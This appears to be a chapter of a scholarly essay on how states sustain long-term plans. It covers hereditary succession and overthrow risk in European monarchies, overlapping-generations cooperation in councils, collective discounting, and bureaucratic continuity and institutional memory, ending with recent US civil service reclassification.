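People may agree that an office continues and still fight over who gets it. A ruler who names no successor gives his supporters less reason to stay loyal as he ages, because nobody can promise to reward them after his death. They may prepare for a fight over the succession or start one early. If he names a successor, that person gains from his death and has the standing to hasten it. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem.

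In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, eases two difficulties of succession. Everyone knows who comes next, and the son is usually so much younger than his father that he does better to wait for the throne than to seize it. A brother close to the king's age has less reason to wait, because he may die first.

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as overthrown if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The table gives their averages under three rules of succession. Under seniority, the throne goes to the ruler's brothers in order of age before the next generation.

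| Rule | Monarchs | Overthrown | Mean reign | Age gap to successor | Followed by a son |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years | 56% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years | 25% |
| Seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years | 22% |

Primogeniture became more common over centuries in which other things also changed. Controlling only for the date of accession, Kokkonen and Sundell find that a king's yearly risk of overthrow was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. With controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was 63 per cent lower. The reduction was still about two-thirds when they compared each state only with itself at other times, an estimate that rests on the twelve states that changed their succession rule. Seniority was the most dangerous rule, so a king was apparently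 safer with no clear successor than with one of his own age.

These comparisons do not rule out the possibility that kings introduced primogeniture once they were already strong. The coding may also make primogeniture look more effective than it was. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law as in force only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year. They applied this test to every succession rule, but it leaves out any primogeniture law that failed at the first attempt.

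In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) attribute the longer reigns of western rulers to the limits that feudal institutions placed on them. Christian kings and Muslim sultans ruled for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but the kings' reigns then grew longer. The timing partly supports this explanation over primogeniture, which spread only in the twelfth century, long after reigns had begun to lengthen. Kokkonen and Sundell found that rulers in states with parliaments, a later form of such limits, faced half the risk of overthrow of rulers in states without them, but they found no clear difference when they compared each state with itself over time. Their measure of parliaments is crude, however, because it records only whether one met at least once in a century.

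*Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018) compares over a thousand monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800 and disputes the view that European rulers were exceptionally stable. It uses marriage and inheritance customs to explain how long rulers lasted. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues 2021) finds that family beyond the heir also mattered. In 27 European monarchies, rulers with more living relatives were less likely to lose the throne.

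### What an heir adds to a ruler's horizon

In the example of the project that costs 1 and pays 0.05 a year, a king who cares only about his own time on the throne refuses it under either succession rule. Under primogeniture, the mean reign of 21.6 years implies a chance of about 4.6 per cent a year that his reign ends, which makes the project worth about 0.85 to him. Under election, the mean reign of 12.4 years implies a chance of about 8.1 per cent, and the project is worth about 0.51.

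Now suppose the king cares about his son's reign as much as his own and expects it to last as long on average. Under primogeniture a son followed in 56 per cent of cases. This raises the value of the project to about 1.26, so the king builds. He would build even if he gave his son's reign only about 0.37 of the weight of his own. In the elective kingdoms a son followed in only a quarter of cases and reigns were shorter, so the value rises only to about 0.63. The figures are rough because they treat the hazard as constant and ignore grandsons, but on these averages a longer reign alone would not change the decision, and the king also needs a good chance of being followed by someone he cares about.

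Heredity therefore mainly affects premise 2 of the argument from short horizons, that leaders discount what comes after them. It gives even a ruler who is not public-spirited a legacy weight above zero, but the state still acts on his horizon, as in premise 3.

Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, used family histories to classify leaders between 1874 and 2004 as hereditary or not. They found faster economic growth under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the executive were weak. This is what one would expect if heredity substitutes for institutions, so that a leader's hopes for his children add little where courts and parliaments already restrain him.

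They compare hereditary rule to a relational contract, an informal bargain that holds because both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. The journal version, *The logic of hereditary rule* (2017), adds that hereditary leadership is more likely to end when growth is poor. That fits the idea of a bargain but complicates the main result. If dynasties lose power when the economy does badly, those that survive will tend to have good growth records whether or not heredity helped. The result is also an average, so it is consistent with Robinson's patient rulers who prefer a poor country, such as the Duvaliers in Haiti.

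### Wars, child kings and family property

Succession remained dangerous. The two scholars who studied primogeniture later examined civil wars in 28 European states over 800 years, according to an abstract quoted in Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020). They used monarchs' natural deaths, because a king's death in a rebellion may be a result of the war rather than its cause. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and the wars became much rarer when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Foreign powers also joined in. *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022), by a co-author of the two scholars, mentions the many international "wars of succession" in European history.

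The evidence also goes against Hobbes's view that the reigning king should choose his heir. Monarchs with that power often put off naming anyone, or named several people in turn. This kind of doubt about the rightful heir led to the Norman invasion of England in 1066. A rule that picks the heir automatically apparently works because it gives the king less power.

Primogeniture also puts children and incompetents on the throne. Hobbes argued that guardianship should go to whoever would gain most from preserving the child's authority and least from his death, and he blamed any trouble on ambitious subjects. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* acknowledges that election and inheritance by brothers had the advantage of producing adult kings who were readier for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell find that primogeniture at first raised the risk that a foreign enemy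 would depose the king, and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years.

No one who introduced this institution can have done so for a benefit 250 years away. Even at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, such a benefit is worth about 8 per cent of its face value. Kings more plausibly wanted the institution's immediate protection against their own nobles. A state can therefore acquire an institution with very distant benefits even if nobody involved was patient.

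Heredity can also preserve a ruling family while harming its country. Hobbes thought a king's private interest was the same as the public's, because a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. Yet he accepted that a king might lawfully leave his realm to a foreigner, by will or through marriage. Of the 19 states in Kokkonen and Sundell's data that kept primogeniture throughout, ten were still independent in 1800 and an enemy conquered only one, Mallorca. The other eight merged into other states, mostly because one ruler came to hold two crowns, which was a success for the dynasty but ended the smaller kingdom.

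The eleven states that kept election or seniority throughout did worse. All of them disappeared, nine by conquest, though Venice, which elected its doges, lasted until 1797.

### Heirs in present-day autocracies

Most present-day autocracies have no formal rule of inheritance, and their leaders still fear the people around them. According to figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik, which Kokkonen and Sundell cite, most departures of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 were unconstitutional, and regime insiders organised more than two-thirds of those. In *Countering Coups*, Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein (2017) found that dictatorships with established succession rules face fewer coups. Their explanation, which is close to Tullock's, is that ambitious insiders with a fair chance of taking over later gain more by waiting than by plotting.

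Kokkonen and Sundell counted 44 rulers who have come to the throne since 1900 in the nine remaining absolute monarchies. Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco practise primogeniture, and none of their rulers in the sample was overthrown. The other six states, where seniority, appointment and family consensus all play a part in succession, each deposed at least one. Three countries with primogeniture are too few to prove much, but Abdulaziz, the founder of Saudi Arabia, worried that a succession dispute would destroy his state.

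In republics, sons tend to inherit when the ruler predates his party. Jason Brownlee (2007) found that elites in such regimes will accept the son to avoid a power struggle, because they have no tested way to choose a leader. Where the party came first, it already has a procedure for choosing one, and hereditary succession is unlikely. Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000, kept the family in power until rebels drove him out in December 2024, after thirteen years of civil war. Inheritance got the regime through the father's death, but a regime's survival is a poor measure of how well it provides for the country's future.

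### What the successor does not inherit

A successor takes over the title, the territory, the treaties and the debts, but he doesn't have to share his predecessor's goals. Costa Rica's restored government, for example, inherited Tinoco's obligations while trying to undo what he had done.

Under primogeniture, birth determines the heir, so a ruler cannot choose one who shares his aims. Appointment allows that choice, but it can go wrong. Empress Elizabeth of Russia named her nephew Peter as heir when he was fourteen, and later fought Prussia for most of the Seven Years' War. Peter, who admired the Prussian king, succeeded her without a contest in January 1762, made peace within months and returned the land her armies had conquered. His wife Catherine deposed him that summer.

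An heir will usually finish a harbour that will bring him revenue, whatever his father's reasons for building it. If it will benefit only his great-grandchildren, or serves an ambition he does not share, he can abandon it after paying the builders for the work already done.

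## How groups with changing members keep long-run bargains

A king who drops his father's plans faces no penalty, because nobody who cared about them has power over him. Members of a council or ministry leave at different times, so someone who breaks an agreement usually must serve for years beside the people who kept it. Economists call this pattern overlapping generations, and Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, used it as a theory of long-lived organisations. People cooperate more in an organisation that will outlast them than they would if they dealt with each other only once.

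### Three members and one agreement

Suppose a council has three members who each serve for three years. One is replaced every year, so there is always a junior, a middle and a senior member. A member who works for a year gives up 4 and produces 6, which all three share equally. That member gets back only 2 and so loses 2, although the council as a whole gains 2. If members thought only about the current year, nobody would work.

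Suppose they agree that the junior and middle members work while the senior member rests, and that everyone stops working for good if anyone shirks. Output is then 12 a year, and each member receives 4.

| Member | Net gain this year if they comply | Still to come | Gain this year from shirking | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0 | 0, then 4 | 2 | nothing |
| Middle | 0 | 4 | 2 | nothing |
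| Senior | 4 | nothing | (already resting) | nothing |

If members multiply next year's benefits by a discount factor δ, the junior member works when 4δ² is at least 2, so δ must be at least about 0.71. The middle member needs a δ of only 0.5, because the reward is a year closer. Members would therefore all comply even if they valued next year's benefits a quarter less than this year's. The threat to stop work is also believable, since anyone who kept working alone would lose 2 a year.

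No threat can make the senior work, because the senior will be gone before anyone can carry it out. Each member therefore gains 4 over a term, instead of the 6 (2 a year) they would gain if all three worked. The newer members do the work, and Cremer likewise finds that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle study seniority rules of this kind when the members vote on them. In the three-member example, the junior and the senior would outvote the middle to require two years of work instead of one. The senior wants the larger output now and the junior wants it later, while the middle would rather stop working immediately.

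The agreement depends on the members' terms overlapping. If all three joined and left together, nobody would work in their last year. The threat to stop work would then deter nobody the year before, so nobody would work in that year or in the first.

A known last day for the institution has the same effect. If a law abolishes the council at the end of 2100, nobody works in 2100. The middle member of 2099 therefore has no reward to look forward to and doesn't work either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains this unravelling, called the chainstore paradox. An uncertain end does far less harm. If the council has a 0.5 per cent chance of abolition each year, the rate at which states have died, a member whose discount factor is 0.97 behaves like one with a factor of 0.965.

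The chapter still treats an uncertain end as an unsatisfactory escape from the paradox, partly because it makes too many outcomes possible. A council on which nobody ever works is as stable as one on which two members always do, and the theory gives no reason to expect the better one. In the laboratory game reported in *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 2001), most people ignored what earlier players had done, even when the experimenters recommended punishing defectors. A real council probably needs somebody to teach newcomers the rule.

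Later theorists showed that the council is not a special case. Salant (1991) analysed the problem in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem, a general result that members can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods when they overlap are long enough. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, added several versions that hold if the group can reward or punish one member without treating the others the same way, a condition Kandori's version does not need.

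### Work that pays off after the worker has left

In the example, work pays off in the same year that members do it. To test premise 3, that a state acts on its leaders' horizon, we need returns that arrive after the members have left. So we now assume that a year's work yields 7 instead of 6, but that the return arrives thirty years later and goes to whoever is on the council then.

Once the council has been running for more than thirty years, its members benefit from work done by people who left long ago. If the council responds to shirking by stopping all work, the shirker loses nothing, because the work behind all three years of their benefits is already done. The council has to take away the shirker's own seat or share instead. A junior who shirks then keeps a share of about 4.67 this year and gets nothing afterward, while one who works gains 0.67 this year, 0.67 next year and 4.67 in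 the third. Working is better if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.86. This threshold is the same whether the returns take thirty years or three hundred.

People who care nothing for posterity can therefore run an institution for the long term. But members in the first thirty years would receive nothing for their work, so either the founders need a more immediate motive, as the kings who introduced primogeniture had, or somebody has to endow the council.

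Expulsion is a powerful penalty in other settings too. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that it can sustain cooperation even when the players know which round is the last. But the threat may not be credible if shrinking the group would hurt the remaining members.

### How patient is a divided group?

So far all the members have had the same discount factor. Suppose instead that a council has two equal blocs, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.90, and decides by averaging the value each bloc puts on a proposal. The table shows how much a benefit of 1 is worth depending on how far in the future it arrives.

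| Years ahead | Patient bloc | Impatient bloc | Average | Loss from waiting one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 1.1% |

The council is impatient about next year but patient about year 50, because the impatient bloc hardly cares what happens in year 50 or year 51 and so in effect leaves the choice between them to the patient bloc. Heal and Millner prove a more general result in *Discounting Under Disagreement*. When a planner divides a common resource efficiently among people who discount the future at different rates, the group's discount rate approaches the lowest rate among its members as the horizon lengthens.

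This can be good for distant projects. If the payments never stop, the project that costs 1 and pays 0.05 a year is worth 4.95 to the patient bloc and 0.45 to the impatient one. The average is 2.70, so the council builds. It would build even if only about an eighth of its members were patient. If the council decided by majority vote, the project would fail once impatient members had a majority, unless patient members could offer them something in return. How far ahead a group looks therefore depends on how it makes decisions as well as on its members.

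The council will not stick to its plans. It prefers 100 now to 104 next year, but it also prefers 104 in year 51 to 100 in year 50. When year 50 comes, it averages again and takes the 100. With these numbers, it plans to wait whenever the choice is nine or more years away, but always takes the 100 when the time comes.

Jackson and Yariv (2011, published 2015) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is very general. Each member of their group has a constant discount factor, and so is individually consistent, and all members experience the same stream of benefits. Suppose the group scores possible streams so that a stream everyone prefers always scores higher, and so that postponing two streams equally never reverses their order. Then, if no two members share a discount factor, the scores reproduce one member's preferences. A group that gives weight to more than one member must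 therefore be inconsistent or sometimes reject what everybody wants.

A compromise discount factor keeps the council's choices consistent over time, but it can overrule a unanimous council. Suppose one bloc uses a factor of 0.99, the other uses 0.90, and a planner uses the midpoint, 0.945. A budget change would give the council 892 more this year, 1,890 less next year and 1,000 more the year after. Each bloc values the change at about +1, but the planner values it at about −1. The loss here is tiny, and a council with these members could use 0.945 for years without anyone noticing it, but the loss grows when the blocs' factors are further apart.

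Majority voting doesn't settle on the middle member's patience either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three members whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. Compared with a level budget, one plan adds 1 now, takes away 6 next year and adds 6 in the third year. Another adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3. Two members prefer the first plan to the level budget, two prefer the second to the first, and two prefer the level budget to the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

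### Sixty people spend for others

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment on this kind of averaging. According to the 2011 draft, sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices that determined payments to groups of three others. The experimenters gave group members artificial discount factors and calculated what each stream of payments was worth to each member, so no one had to wait for money.

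In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third got 80 either way. The values to the three members were 105, 105 and 80 for an immediate payment of 105, and 32, 144 and 80 for a payment of 160 one period later, so the earlier payment had the larger total. With both payments postponed by one period, the values were 21, 95 and 80 for the earlier payment and 6, 130 and 80 for the later one, which now had the larger total. More than a third of participants chose the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second.

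Over all such pairs, three-quarters of the sixty participants were present-biased and only one was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they were adding up the payoffs. The others also gave some weight to equality.

The result is weak evidence about impatience because the participants were not waiting for anything. Their choices were inconsistent because they were adding up other people's valuations. Each also decided alone, not as part of a committee, with no colleagues to argue with and no past decisions to defend. The draft mentions additional sessions in which participants voted and produced cycles much as the theory predicts, but gives no details.

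There is also a way round the theorem, based on two requirements that Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal distinguish in *Collective intertemporal choice*. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best at every later date. Time invariance means that the group judges the future in the same way whatever the date. One person with a constant discount factor satisfies both. A divided group can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance and keeps judging everything from its founding year.

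To follow its original plan, the council in year 50 would have to give the patient bloc over 99 per cent of the weight. The impatient half of the members, many of them not yet born when the plan began, would have to accept almost no say. A group with changing members is unlikely to agree to that every year. If it keeps to the plan, it is probably because a commitment device, such as a constitutional rule or a fund that it cannot easily touch, stops it from averaging again.

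### Counting people who are not yet born

The economist Martin Weitzman (2001) applied the same arithmetic in *Gamma Discounting*. He asked more than two thousand economists what rate to use for long-term projects such as slowing climate change. Their answers averaged about 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. When he averaged the weights that these rates imply, the yearly rate fell from about 4 per cent in the near future to about 1.9 per cent after fifty years and 1.2 per cent after a hundred. Weitzman saw the falling rate as guidance for policy, but Jackson and Yariv would point out that a government which restarts the schedule every year will keep revising its plans. His planner is more patient about the far future than the average economist, though never more patient than the most patient one.

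Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, do derive a planner who is more patient than everyone. They note that the earlier theorem counts only people alive now. Their planner has to agree with a choice only when every person in every present and future generation prefers it. The planner must give all of these people some weight and uses a single constant discount factor.

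The argument is short when each generation lives for one year and people care about their descendants' consumption. Suppose the planner gives a bloc a weight of λ this year. Its current members discount next year's spending by a factor δᵢ, so they contribute λδᵢ to the planner's valuation of that spending. Next year's members add their own weight, and they don't discount spending in their own year. If two blocs want different things from public spending, the planner can keep a constant discount factor δ and the same balance between their wishes only if each bloc's total weight on next year's spending equals its λδ. The planner's δ must therefore be higher than every bloc's δᵢ, so with blocs at 0.99 and 0.90, it must be above 0.99.

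If everybody wants the same things, only the total across the blocs matters, so with a finite time horizon the planner need only be more patient than the least patient bloc. If the horizon is long enough, even the slightest difference in taste raises the planner's minimum discount factor from the lowest among the blocs to the highest. A single very patient citizen could therefore set the minimum for a whole country, which makes the result a rather fragile guide to policy.

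Feng and Ke think their result can justify discount rates close to zero. It shows that such rates are compatible with their assumptions, but it requires them only if somebody in the population is already that patient. Economists have also long disagreed about whether a planner should count future generations directly, and Feng and Ke list Stephen Marglin among those who thought that a government should reflect only the preferences of people now living. Their theorem describes what a planner ought to do, and future generations have no members in real cabinets, so Jackson and Yariv's result is more relevant as evidence about how states behave.

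### Where states differ from the council

The three-member council keeps its agreement because everyone can see who worked. In the simple version, a member with a discount factor of 0.97 complies if colleagues notice shirking at least 53 per cent of the time. In the thirty-year version, they must notice it about 88 per cent of the time. Yet work for the distant future is the hardest for colleagues to judge, since an engineer who skimps on a sea wall may have retired before a storm exposes the fault. *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions* (Lancia and Russo, 2018) studies organisations that see contributions imperfectly and whose members also put effort into outside activities. Such an organisation's ability to enforce cooperation depends on what it ties its rewards to. A ministry can check whether an official followed the inspection procedure long before anyone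 learns whether the wall holds, so procedures may serve long-run goals better than their reputation suggests.

Members also have to believe that their reward will still be there when their turn comes. A purge breaks the agreement even with people who kept their side of it. With a discount factor of 0.97, the simple version survives an annual removal risk of up to about 27 per cent. National leaders lose office at about 24 per cent a year, so officials with equally insecure jobs would barely keep the agreement. The thirty-year version fails at about 12 per cent. Therefore, if a state makes its officials' careers as uncertain as its ministers', work on distant projects stops first, while routine cooperation continues and the institution still looks healthy.

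If a new government replaces the whole staff on a fixed date, everybody knows which day is the last. Staff then have no reason to cooperate on that day, so they have none the day before, and so on backwards. Career officials avoid this problem because their jobs continue when ministers leave.

The theory doesn't require the group's work to benefit anyone outside it. Officers in a military government might rotate through the ministries that offer the largest bribes, with juniors doing the dangerous work of keeping the others in power and seniors collecting the bribes. Such a government satisfies the same inequalities as an honest council, and may keep its agreement for longer if it is more secure. Like Robinson's patient dictators, the officers can plan far ahead and still prefer the country to be poor.

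Much depends on where the shared 6 comes from. If it is a portion of what the whole country produces, the members gain when the country does, as Olson's stationary bandit gains from his subjects' output. Venice's patricians held high office only briefly, but they had this kind of stake because they lived from the city's trade all their lives. A salaried official has less of a stake, because the salary is the same whether or not the harbour makes money.

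## What civil services remember and forget

A salaried official may gain nothing when a harbour becomes profitable, but his job still requires him to carry out the ministry's existing decisions, even under a new minister who would have decided otherwise. How often officials manage this is a test of premise 3, the claim that a state acts on its leaders' time horizon.

### How a plan gets past a new minister

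Suppose a ministry is building a sea wall that costs 100, spread evenly over ten years. After four years a new government takes office. The new minister thinks a finished wall would be worth 50, so she would never have started it. On these figures, she should also stop it now, because the remaining work costs 60. But several features of a permanent administration make her likely to finish it anyway.

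The engineers who planned the wall are still in their posts under the new minister. The German sociologist Max Weber built the standard model of such an administration. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises it as a professional, rule-bound body of public servants, chosen on merit and arranged in a hierarchy. In the extract *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (1922), Weber observes that regular disciplinary procedures stop a superior from treating subordinates as he pleases, and that officials come to expect a secure post, orderly promotion and a pension. The minister therefore cannot dismiss the engineers for having served her predecessor. Their overlapping careers also give them reason to keep bargains with one another.

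Civil services also keep files, which Weber thought essential to a modern office. The files record why the engineers chose the wall's height and what the ministry owes the contractor, so a newcomer can take over the work. In another extract, Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy*, Weber describes duties as belonging to the office, with the organisation making "methodical provision" for people to go on fulfilling them. An inspector visits the wall the year after an election just as he did the year before, without anyone having to order it.

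Under a standing plan, work on an approved project continues until someone decides to stop it, and a new minister has many other decisions to make. Budgets that run for several years add a financial reason to continue. British spending reviews fix departments' budgets for some years ahead, and the United States Congress, which votes most money annually, usually funds a whole warship at the start. Suppose a contract signed by the minister's predecessor requires the ministry to pay the contractor 20 if it cancels the wall. Cancelling then saves 40 instead of 60, so she finishes the wall, which is worth 50 to her, even though she is no more patient than before.

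Finally, officials write the paper that sets out the minister's options. Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and thought officials strengthened their position by keeping what they knew secret. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, joked that officials like to offer a choice between nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. The paper on the sea wall might offer completion, an expensive redesign, or cancellation with an estimate of the flood damage. Contracts and standing plans make it harder for the minister to act on her own view, but by choosing the options, officials can replace her view with theirs.

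Weber thought a bureaucracy would work for anyone who gained control of it, so he did not conclude that officials rule. He thought even an occupying army need only replace the people at the top. A government with clear aims can use the same staff and files to pursue different policies.

### Two presidents and one security policy

Before he became president, Barack Obama criticised much of George W. Bush's security policy, but in office he kept most of it. He ended torture, but the prison at Guantánamo Bay stayed open, the covert programmes and missile defence continued, and by September 2012 he had authorised 283 drone strikes in Pakistan, six times as many as Bush. In *National Security and Double Government*, Michael Glennon (2014) argues that policy changed so little because presidents no longer have much control over its direction.

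Glennon, a professor of international law, adapts an idea from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who thought that the English monarchy and House of Lords impressed the public while the Cabinet and the Commons governed. Glennon argues that in American security policy, the president, Congress and the courts now impress the public, while several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law-enforcement agencies make most of the key decisions. He calls these officials "Trumanites" because Congress created the CIA and the National Security Council under Harry Truman in 1947.

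Glennon's explanation depends on how few people presidents can appoint and how officials advance. A president can appoint between 3,000 and 4,000 people across the government. In 2004 only 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees of the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees. Presidents must therefore take many of their policymakers from the agencies that those policymakers are supposed to direct. These officials rise by being reliable and never seeming naive. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith recalled being told by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, that he always advised against using force. An official with that reputation loses influence, so ambitious ones learn to sound moderate and tough. Glennon insists that nobody conspired to bring this about and that officials are responding openly to their incentives.

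Glennon names sixteen senior officials who served under both Bush and Obama, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Several of them held posts that the president fills, and Obama kept Bush's Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, so the continuity of staff was partly Obama's decision. Both presidents also faced the same enemies under largely the same laws, and a candidate who sees secret intelligence for the first time may change his mind. Glennon's comparison of two presidents cannot separate these explanations from his own.

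In his review, Clifford Bob calls Glennon's argument "powerful and troubling" because it implies that the people with real power do not answer to voters. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* describes the argument as only partly correct. Agencies have wide powers, some of which Congress gave them by statute, but the White House led the policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. One change of president is not enough to show whether foreign policy in general stays constant.

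Even if Glennon is right, most of what he describes is policy continuity, which doesn't require a long time horizon. Drone strikes respond to current threats, and officials who continue them under a new president aren't giving up anything for a distant benefit. Missile defence comes closer to doing so, because it takes decades to develop.

### Oaks for a navy that stopped using them

The best-known story of officials working for a distant date comes from Sweden. Around 1830 the state began planting oaks on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern, to provide timber for warships. An oak takes about 150 years to mature. Stewart Brand writes in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) that the forestry department sent the navy a letter in 1980 saying that its timber was ready. Other accounts date the letter to 1975, and the reported number of trees ranges from 20,000 to 300,000. In Brand's version, only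 a bishop objected to the planting. He expected that there would still be wars in the 1990s but thought that people might be building ships from something else.

He was right. European navies began launching armoured warships around 1860, when the oaks were about thirty years old and needed about 120 more years to grow. The plan also outlasted the constitution under which parliament adopted it, which Sweden replaced in 1975.

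At the discount rate of about 1.5 per cent used earlier for a state, timber that will be worth 100 after 150 years is worth about 11 at planting. It is worth nothing to a minister who cares only about his own time in office. The planting was therefore an investment for a distant return, and it would have been sensible if the navy had gone on using oak.

The trees' survival is weaker evidence of patience. Young oaks are worth little as timber and cost little to leave standing, and the foresters' duty was to look after them whether or not the navy still wanted them. If the plantation had needed a large grant every year, some finance minister would have asked what it was for, which might have ended the project or led to a better use for the land. Because nobody had to decide again to keep the oaks, nobody had to notice that their original purpose had gone. The mistake wasted little money because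 an oak forest is still worth having. Keeping a fleet of wooden ships in repair for as long would have wasted far more.

### How governments lose their memory

Plans that need active support are more fragile, because somebody has to remember why they matter. Christopher Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, argued that public bodies were losing their memories just as computers let them store more than ever. Some offices never write down their decisions, or lose the records. Others have records but cannot retrieve them quickly, or could easily find them but don't think to look.

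Pollitt thinks constant reorganisation is one reason civil services forget. The British National Health Service went through major restructuring in 1982, 1984, 1989–91, 1995 and 1997–98, and a hospital chief executive told him proudly that she had removed all but one of her directors within eighteen months. Moving records from paper to computers also lost information, since some databases delete old entries as new ones arrive. Careers also became shorter. Ambitious staff at the European Commission moved about every three years, and an official there told Pollitt that some did not know the archives of past analyses existed. Consultants were also selling management techniques whose inventors taught that the past did not matter.

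His evidence is suggestive but thin, as he acknowledges. He searched the indexes of ten books on public management and found 58 entries on change but only one on older ideas related to memory, such as continuity, experience and precedent. The rest of his evidence comes from interviews and other scholars' case studies. He concludes that nobody had done the research needed to estimate how common the problem was.

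Suppose a unit of thirty people wrote a flood plan ten years ago. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, ten or eleven of the people who wrote the plan are still there to explain it. If a third leaves each year, as at the Commission, probably one or none is left. Files can make up for only some of this loss. Susan Allott (2025) describes Kathy Melling, a policy expert at the British Department of Health, whose cross-government team the new coalition government disbanded to save money. Melling spent the team's last evening in 2011 in the office, after weeks of archiving its work. Her successors could read the documents, if they knew to look, but they could not ask the team anything.

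Alastair Stark's *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019) offers more systematic evidence from 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public-sector leaders in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It traces what happened to the lessons of public inquiries into the English floods of 2007, the Australian bushfires of 2009, the Christchurch earthquake of 2011 and the SARS epidemic in Ontario. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government summarises these cases in *Why government agencies forget* (2019). They are good cases for judging a government's patience because preparing for a disaster that may not recur for decades is much like investing for a distant return.

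Interviewees most often blamed staff turnover and restructuring for the forgetting. Agencies also forgot when they lost the people who could tell newcomers why a rule existed. Some lessons were lost as agencies struggled to fit new rules into already complicated planning laws. Some forgetting was deliberate, because old failures can be embarrassing. After the bushfires, it helped that an independent monitor kept checking whether the government had kept its promises.

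The central departments that work most closely with the leader forgot fastest, because ambitious officials pass through them quickly. Departments responsible for one policy area did somewhat better, partly because outside interest groups kept reminding them. Expert agencies remembered best, since specialists stay for years and see preserving this memory as part of their job. A state's memory is therefore weakest among the officials who advise its leader, even though they are best placed to correct the leader's short horizon.

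Interviews show only what people believe their organisations have forgotten, and all four cases followed a disaster bad enough to cause an inquiry. Later work reaches a similar conclusion, however. *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026) compares Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and finds that officials cannot always recall or use what their predecessors knew.

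Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, points out that forgetting can be useful, because people who are not bound by old decisions can try something new, and that staff who change posts carry knowledge with them. He describes ministers, who change jobs constantly and have no time to look back, as "hyper-amnesiacs", but he worries about offices that keep a practice and forget the reason for it. Pollitt likewise notes that organisations can lose touch with their past and still cling to procedures that no longer serve them. An office that has forgotten the reason for a practice cannot tell a new minister whether to keep it.

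### The American reclassification

Weber's mechanism starts with secure careers, but since 2025 the United States government has made many of them less secure, and its civilian workforce has shrunk quickly. According to a January 2026 analysis in *Science*, about 335,000 federal employees left in 2025, roughly one in seven. They included some 10,000 people with doctorates in science or health subjects, about 14 per cent of those in post at the end of 2024. Many of those who left resigned or retired, so these figures overstate the risk of dismissal, but they do show how many experienced people the government lost within a year.

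Shortly before the 2020 election, Donald Trump created Schedule F, a category with weaker job protections for officials involved in policy. Joe Biden abolished it and strengthened career protections in 2024, and Trump revived the idea on his first day back in office (Luhby 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the government's employment rules, issued the final rule for the category, now called Schedule Policy/Career. It estimated that the rule would cover 50,000 posts, about 2 per cent of the workforce.

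People in these posts can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body, if their agency suspends, demotes or dismisses them. They also cannot challenge the reclassification, though they can still go to court over discrimination or retaliation. According to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), the president makes the final decision on which posts to reclassify.

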